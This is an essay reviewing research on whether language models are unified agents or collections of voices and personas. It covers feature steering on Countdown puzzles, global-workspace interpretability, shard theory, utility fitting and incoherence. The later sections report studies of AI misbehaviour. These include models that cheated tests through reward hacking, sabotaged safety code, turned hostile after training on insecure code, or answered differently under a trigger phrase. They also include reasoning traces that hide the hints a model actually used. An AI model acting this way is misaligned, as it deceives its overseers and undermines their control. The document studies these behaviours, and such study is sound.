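For this experiment Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They examined one of its middle layers with a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that converts the numbers inside a layer into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 32,768 features, they chose one that is active on expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!" About 66% of the contexts in which it was active were conversations, a larger share than for 99% of the other features.

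They then strengthened this feature at every step while the model wrote. If h is the list of numbers in the layer, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature and s is a chosen strength, the altered layer is

h′ = h + s × d.

The model's task was a puzzle called Countdown, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles the results were as follows:

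| Strength (s) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

All four conversational behaviours became more common at +10 and less common at −10. At +15, accuracy was lower again.

Doubling the number of solved puzzles is a large effect, and it shows that whatever this feature represents helps the model solve them. The experiment does not show that the help comes from conversation. In a second test, Kim and colleagues picked 300 conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones at random, strengthened them one at a time, and tried each on 16 puzzles. Accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher with the conversational features than with the others, which suggests that most of the first feature's benefit comes from something more specific to that feature than being conversational.

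Even those 4 points may be due to how the features were selected. Unlike the non-conversational features, the random conversational ones had to be features that tend to be active near the start of a sentence. A feature that affects how sentences begin may change what the model tries next, even if it has nothing to do with conversation.

One example from the experiment suggests a simpler explanation for the main result, because one patient person could have written the model's whole trace. The model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph, used numbers that were not in the puzzle and got the answer wrong. With the feature strengthened, it wrote a much longer trace, abandoned one attempt after another and finally reached a correct answer, (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). It then checked the sum and confirmed that it had used each number once.

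Kim and colleagues looked for this kind of effect by counting four problem-solving strategies: checking a result, backtracking after a dead end, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. Steering increased all four. A steered trace had about 5.8 more checks than an unsteered one and about 0.9 more instances of backtracking, although longer traces leave more room for both. They estimate that the four strategies account for about 22% of the feature's effect on accuracy and that the rest is direct.

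The "direct" effect includes everything that the judge's counts missed. For example, the model could make the same number of checks but at more useful moments, or try more combinations of numbers between checks. Either would appear in the analysis as a direct effect of the conversational feature, so the 22% is probably a minimum for the contribution of ordinary careful problem solving.

Kim's group also found that strengthening the feature activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. They had used a language model to classify the features from short descriptions, and it labeled 5,455 as personality and 15,436 as expertise, together almost two-thirds of the list. The personality group includes informal expressions of confusion or frustration, and the expertise group includes programming terms. With categories this broad, almost any text that was more varied would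 seem to contain a more varied set of people.

### Training on dialogues

Steering changes a model that has already learned to reason. To study how the conversational style develops, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to solve Countdown puzzles. The model earned 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format, but none for conversation. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common throughout training. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation changed little.

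At step 40 the model listed possible sums mechanically. By step 120 it was writing things like "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", and the judge found two personalities, one methodical and one exploratory. Kim and colleagues interpret "we" as a sign that the voices recognise themselves as a group. But mathematicians often write "we" in papers they wrote alone, and language models have learned from many such papers.

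Rewarding the model only for correct answers led it to write more conversationally, which is evidence that something in this style was useful. But training can only strengthen habits the model already shows at least occasionally, and the model gets these from text written by people. In that text, questions, doubts and corrections often occur in discussions or in records of someone thinking aloud. If checking an answer improves the model's score, training will make checking more common, and may do the same for the conversational phrases that usually accompany it.

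Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of conversational form from that of content by training copies of a small model on examples before reinforcement learning. A larger model wrote dialogues in which two, three or four characters solved Countdown puzzles, and some copies learned from 500 correct ones. Other copies learned from monologues that solved the same puzzles correctly. All of them then went through the same reinforcement learning.

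| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two versions of Qwen eventually reached similar accuracy, so the dialogues mainly helped it learn faster. For Llama, the gap between the two versions widened during training, and at step 150 the version that began with dialogues solved more than twice as many puzzles as the other.

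This is the best evidence in the study that conversational form helps, but the training examples also differed in how they solved problems. In the dialogue that Kim and colleagues reproduce, one character reaches 20, the other notices that this is not the target, and they try again. The matching monologue goes straight to the solution and then checks it. Training on the dialogue therefore teaches a model to recover from a failed attempt as well as to write in several voices.

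In an earlier paper, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B examples of checking and backtracking before training it on Countdown. The model improved much more than it had without them, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. A fairer test of Kim's dialogues would compare them with monologues that contain the same number of failed attempts and corrections. If the dialogues still produced faster learning, that would be stronger evidence that the separate voices help.

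Kim and colleagues also report that models trained on Countdown dialogues were later quicker to learn to detect false political headlines than models without that training, which suggests they had learned something more general than arithmetic. However, the comparison did not include models trained on monologues, so the benefit could have come from practice at writing out any kind of reasoning. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning makes a more limited claim about training. It states that dialogues speed up learning compared with base models and does not mention monologues.

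### One writer or several

A reasoning model writes its trace one word or piece of a word at a time, using the same parameters throughout. When the judge assigns one sentence to a planner and the next to a sceptic, the same network wrote both, each time with access to everything already in the trace. The copies in a debate, by contrast, first answer without seeing one another's work.

A vote gains accuracy from independent errors, but the voices in a society of thought are not independent, because they share one trace. If the planner makes a mistaken assumption, the sceptic may repeat it after reading it. The voices would therefore have to help by finding and correcting errors. Countdown suits this unusually well, because the model can calculate whether an expression equals the target and keep the right answer when it finds one. Choi's group needed an answer key to give debate that advantage.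 A disputed question in history or ethics offers no such quick check, so an internal argument might help much less there.

The trace also may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When DeepSeek-R1 used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 39% of the time. A trace that omits the real reason for an answer could also contain a disagreement that had no effect on that answer. Similarly, the split-brain patient P.S. gave a fluent but wrong explanation for choosing the shovel.

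The words in a trace can also serve as working memory, since a model that writes "52 − 77 = −25" can read this result later and use it. The steering experiment also shows that changing the model's internal activity can change its style and accuracy together. To test the voices themselves, researchers could rewrite each trace in a flat style, keeping every calculation and correction, and let the model continue from the rewritten version. If it solved as many problems as before, the conversational style would have contributed little.

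Kim and colleagues write that their aim is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They add that the distinction is unclear, since some theories hold that human thinking develops out of conversations with others. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions. If the sceptic in R1's chemistry trace were a subagent, it should keep the same beliefs and aims whenever it returned, and knowing them should help an observer predict its next objection. Having a judge sort the sentences of a finished trace into voices does not test this.

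On present evidence, the voices are easier to explain as roles that one model adopts and drops as needed. A novelist can write a convincing quarrel without becoming two people, and writing it may help her notice a weakness in the plot. Minsky's theory does not require parts that are any more like people than these roles. He explained thinking through parts that each do less than the whole mind, whereas each voice in a reasoning trace uses the entire model.

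### A shared workspace inside the model

Research from Anthropic, published six months after Kim's study, bears on what the voices could have in common. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that these models have something that works like the global workspace in Baars's theory of consciousness, which makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once.

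*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes the search for such a workspace with a new tool, the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how a model's internal activity affects its eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it has not yet done so.

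Suppose someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The model can answer "eight" without writing "spider". While the model works on the question, the lens should detect any activity inside the model that would generally make it more likely to mention spiders.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations they found the *J-space*. According to the same summary, it has all five of the properties they expected of a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate it in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison with human thought by noting that people can describe some of what happens in their brains, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning, while the processes that keep them upright and breathing run automatically.

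The lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words, so we should expect the model to be able to report them. The evidence for a workspace depends on whether the model also uses them for other things, such as working out an intermediate step or carrying an idea from one task to another. An experimenter can test this by changing a representation and observing whether the reasoning changes. In the spider example, replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" should change the answer from eight to six.

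In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts. They include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the research. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, while the report was still changing, and some of the later findings came partly in response to their queries. The exchange probably improved the experiments, but it is not the same as a separate laboratory repeating them on other models.

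The workspace finding gives some support to Minsky's picture of a mind made of specialised parts, like the attention heads in GPT-2 small, because a workspace is useful only if a system has many processes that can draw on it. But Minsky expected agencies to have private internal languages and to exploit one another without understanding. A model with a shared space whose contents many processes can use would be more unified than that.

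If a model has a single workspace, the planner and the sceptic in its reasoning trace would draw on the same small set of active concepts. By contrast, each hemisphere of a split brain can hold information that the other lacks, and copies of a model in a debate have separate internal activity and share only what they write. The findings of Kim's and Gurnee's groups are compatible, because a model could use one workspace to produce a conversation among several characters.

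The lens might also help to show whether those characters correspond to anything inside the model. Researchers could record the J-space while a model writes a trace and compare the parts that a judge assigns to different voices. If a characteristic set of concepts became active each time the sceptic returned, before any sceptical words appeared, the sceptic would be more than a style of writing. If the active concepts followed only the steps of the problem, the division into voices would mostly come from the judge. Even a recurring pattern would not establish that the voices have separate goals, because one workspace can serve a single set of aims or personas with different aims at different moments.

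## Whether trained models pursue one set of goals

A model whose voices share one workspace could still pursue different goals on different occasions. To test this, researchers have asked models thousands of questions about their preferences, repeated the same task many times, and trained models to have one bad habit to see whether they develop others. Money-pump arguments imply that systems will become more consistent as they become more capable, but the results only partly support this.

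### Shard theory and the maze

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published *shard theory* in 2022 to explain where human values come from. On their account, rewards build up many separate drives, or shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard becomes active in situations like the ones that produced it. A baby who gets juice after grabbing a pouch becomes more likely to grab pouches, then to crawl towards them, and later to make plans that lead to juice. The drive has little influence when there is no juice around. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which rewards the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

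AI developers also train systems with rewards, so the theory might apply to those systems too. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such drives in a small neural network. Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead.

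The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. This was over a third fewer wrong guesses, so the choice depended partly on the maze, but the model still failed to predict more than one choice in six.

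Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the network's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. The two distances can differ greatly, since cheese just behind a wall may be close in a straight line but twenty steps away by the corridors. An agent that weighed the value of the cheese against the effort of reaching it would base its choice on the number of steps. The cheese seems to have attracted the network more when it looked near, much as a visible juice pouch attracts the baby.

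Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that were active at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the network to a spot with no cheese, although this didn't work everywhere. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

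The researchers could also change the two attractions separately. Subtracting the pattern of activity that the cheese normally caused made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and adding a pattern associated with the corner made it more likely to go to the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese pattern didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't stop the network from going to the corner.

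These results support the idea that one trained system can have several goals that depend on its surroundings, but they don't show that it contains subagents. The rule "go to the cheese if it looks close" predicts one attraction well, and nothing in the study suggests that either attraction has beliefs or makes plans. The network was also tiny, with 3.5 million parameters, and did only one kind of task.

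The maze experiment influenced method more than theory. Researchers soon began adding patterns of activity to language models to change their behaviour, as Kim's group later did with Countdown puzzles. Shard theory still has no agreed definition that would let researchers count the shards in a network. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience and found that it resembled well-established kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but left out top-down influences. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book may change her response to dozens of dishes at once, without a separate reward for refusing each one.

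### Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

A language model can compare almost any outcomes that fit into a sentence, so it allows a much broader test than the maze network, which had only two places to go. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 language models pairs of these and told them to choose one from each pair. They usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders.

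If a model has one utility function, a single list of numbers should explain all these choices. Because the answers vary, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. The model should pick the first over the second 84% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. The formula then predicts that it will pick the first over the third 98% of the time. If it actually picked each of them half the time, no single list would fit well.

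Mazeika and colleagues used some of a model's choices to assign a number to each outcome, then used the numbers to predict its other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger, more capable models. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as models grew. In the largest models they appeared in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas random choices would produce them in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes.

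This is the best evidence so far that a language model's preferences resemble those of a unified agent, but it comes mostly from answers to hypothetical questions. In a more open-ended test, the researchers asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the fitted ranking still failed to predict more than a third of the answers.

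Another of their experiments counts against unity over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly, and hyperbolic curves fitted better as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also made Ainslie's impatient chooser plan to wait for $100 and then take $60. Every question included the option of money now, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would reverse a plan in the same way.

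The method also can't be used to determine whether a model's preferences are complete, which matters for Thornley's plan to train agents with gaps in their preferences. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" regardless of the order of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treated such answers as an even split, which improved the fit, and concluded that the models were expressing indifference. But a model with a preferential gap would answer the same way. An experimenter could try to distinguish indifference from a gap with Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option.

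### When the wording changes

A preference that belongs to the model should stay the same when the question is presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in seven languages, rephrased them, added typos, relabeled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same.

Other studies have found less stability. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested methods for measuring which cultures' values a language model shares. They found that the models' answers varied so much with the format of the questions that small choices by the experimenter could change the conclusion. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Zhuojun Gu and colleagues, compared the principles models endorse with the choices they make in particular situations, and reported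 that slightly changing a prompt's format could often reverse the choice.

Models sometimes give different answers to identically worded questions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same multiple-choice question about being disconnected, and its answer switched between A and B in almost every sample. They chose this example because it was among the most variable in their data, so it isn't typical.

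Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between averages and single answers, because a model with a stable ranking can still answer close questions inconsistently. Suppose the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 0.25 and the denominator is again 1. The model should then pick the better outcome 60% of the time, and two separate answers will agree only 52% of the time. With a difference of 2, they will agree about 95% of the time.

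Averaging can also hide a conflict. If a model chooses x 90% of the time under one wording and y 90% of the time under another, the average is an even split, and the model looks indifferent although it has a strong preference under each wording. Mazeika's comparisons would detect this if it happened often, because the utilities fitted under the two wordings would differ. But those comparisons covered only two models, both now much weaker than the best available.

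Even strong effects of wording on a model's preferences are poor evidence that it has rival goals. According to Hägele and colleagues, Romanou and colleagues found in 2026 that rewording questions without changing their meaning could lower a model's accuracy by up to 12%. Rival goals are not an obvious explanation for different answers to the same factual question. The same sensitivity to wording could explain at least some of the changes in preferences. The instability findings therefore weaken the case that a model is one agent, but they add little support for the view that it is several.

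### Errors that vary from run to run

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent systems might behave less like agents with a single goal and more like a "hot mess". To test this, Hägele and colleagues divided a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in its average behaviour over many runs, and *variance* measures how much individual runs differ from that average. The total is

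error = bias² + variance,

and *incoherence* is variance divided by error. A model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0. If its mistakes vary so much that they cancel out on average, the incoherence is 1.

In an invented example, two models each write four versions of a program, and four automatic tests check every version. Each version fails one test. The first model's versions all fail the fourth test, while the second model's versions each fail a different one.

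| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails a different test each time | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

The second model's average pass rate on each test is 0.75, which is 0.25 short of a perfect score. Its squared bias is therefore 0.0625, and the rest of its error is variance. Both models fail equally often, but only the first seems like it might be pursuing the wrong goal.

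Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to programming tasks, and a probability-based version of it to multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times on each question. Incoherence was higher on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. Because hard questions might both take longer and lead to more scattered mistakes, they also compared the longer half of the runs on the same question with the shorter half. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

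Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that more room to reason gives a model more chance to correct itself, while a run that becomes long without such an instruction may have gone wrong. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, as expected, because it cancels out differences between runs.

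The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as incoherent or more so, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 gave similar results on general-knowledge questions, but in Llama 3 incoherence did not rise with model size on the hardest ones. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

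A model can improve even as its incoherence rises. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, but incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. Something like this happened when the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably.

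Hägele and colleagues also include an earlier survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The groups had only five and six people, and the rankings mostly show how intelligent or coherent the subjects seemed to them. People may also find it easier to name a single goal for an ant than for a university because they know more about what universities do.

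They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The evidence is good for the models and tasks they tested, but all the tasks had a clear target, and the researchers believed that training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that bias could dominate if training did reward the wrong thing. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of that danger, because hundreds of agents kept working towards the same unintended aim.

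The measure therefore gives only limited support to the view that these models are not unified agents. A chess player whose only goal is to win every game may still blunder differently each time, and her losses would be highly incoherent by Hägele's definition.

### Training that changes the whole character

A fitted utility function may not describe the model as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each imitation. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One network can thus produce several orderly sets of preferences, depending on which person it imitates.

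Training can change the character a model plays even when no one names the new one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, about 20% of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as claims that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples openly asked for harmful code, as *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) also notes.

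The code was the same in both cases, so learning to write bad code can't by itself have made the model hostile. The examples differed in the kind of assistant they implied. An assistant who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious, while one who supplies it for a computer security class is being helpful.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks where it could earn rewards by fooling the tests. Once it learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other situations. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this other bad behavior, even though the model still cheated.

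In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to compare its activity before and after narrow training on bad answers. One feature that became more active was also active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers more often, and weakening it made the retrained model give them less often. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour.

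These experiments fit a theory that Anthropic calls the persona selection model and credits to several earlier writers. A language model first learns to predict text by many kinds of author, and so learns to imitate many characters. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default result, and that developers would not know how to avoid it.

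Anthropic's *assistant axis* compares the Assistant with other characters a model can play. Researchers told three models to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity for each. They found a direction in this activity that ran from roles like the Assistant to more fantastical ones. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant's end made the model more likely to take on another identity.

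The persona experiments count partly against shard theory. If training had built a separate drive for each situation, one might expect training on insecure code to change mainly how the model writes code. But it also changed the model's answers to questions about philosophy and personal advice, which suggests that many of a model's tendencies are linked and can change together. In another of Betley's experiments, however, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase was present. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase appeared and rarely without it, so one network could behave like two different characters depending on the situation.

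While the Assistant is active, treating it as one agent may predict the model's behaviour fairly well, but this doesn't show that the network behind it has goals. The network might be like a computer that runs one program and then another without preferring either, or it might have an aim of its own that the Assistant conceals. *The persona selection model* treats the possibility of agency outside the Assistant as an important open question. The experiments on narrow training do not settle this question, because a change of character and a change in a deeper goal could produce the same answers.

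### Why inconsistency does not reveal subagents

Hägele's measure and the maze experiment concern two kinds of inconsistency. If the maze network always went to the cheese in one maze and always went to the corner in another, its goal would change with the maze. Hägele's measure would still detect no incoherence, because repeated runs of the same maze would agree.

Suppose a retrained model gives a hostile answer to a particular question in 20% of runs. If each hostile answer counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. Incoherence, the share of the total squared error due to variance, is 80%. The figure would be the same if the model had one goal and sometimes made mistakes, if it adopted one of two consistent characters at the start of each run, or if two subagents competed and the hostile one won a fifth of the time.

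Longer conversations could help distinguish these explanations. Two answers in a row would both be hostile 4% of the time if each were an independent blunder, but 20% of the time if the model adopted one character for the whole conversation. However, a model's earlier answers are part of its input, so one chance blunder might also lead to more hostile answers. To test this, an experimenter could replace a hostile first answer with a friendly one and see whether the next answer was still hostile.

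Even if it did, the cause might be a lasting tendency to play one character. To show that the model contained two subagents, the experimenter would need evidence that both were active at once and that each used new information to serve its own goal. For example, telling the model that a harmless-looking action would later help the hostile side should make one part favour that action and the other oppose it. The maze researchers could strengthen one attraction and weaken another, but they had no evidence that either attraction could use information in this way.
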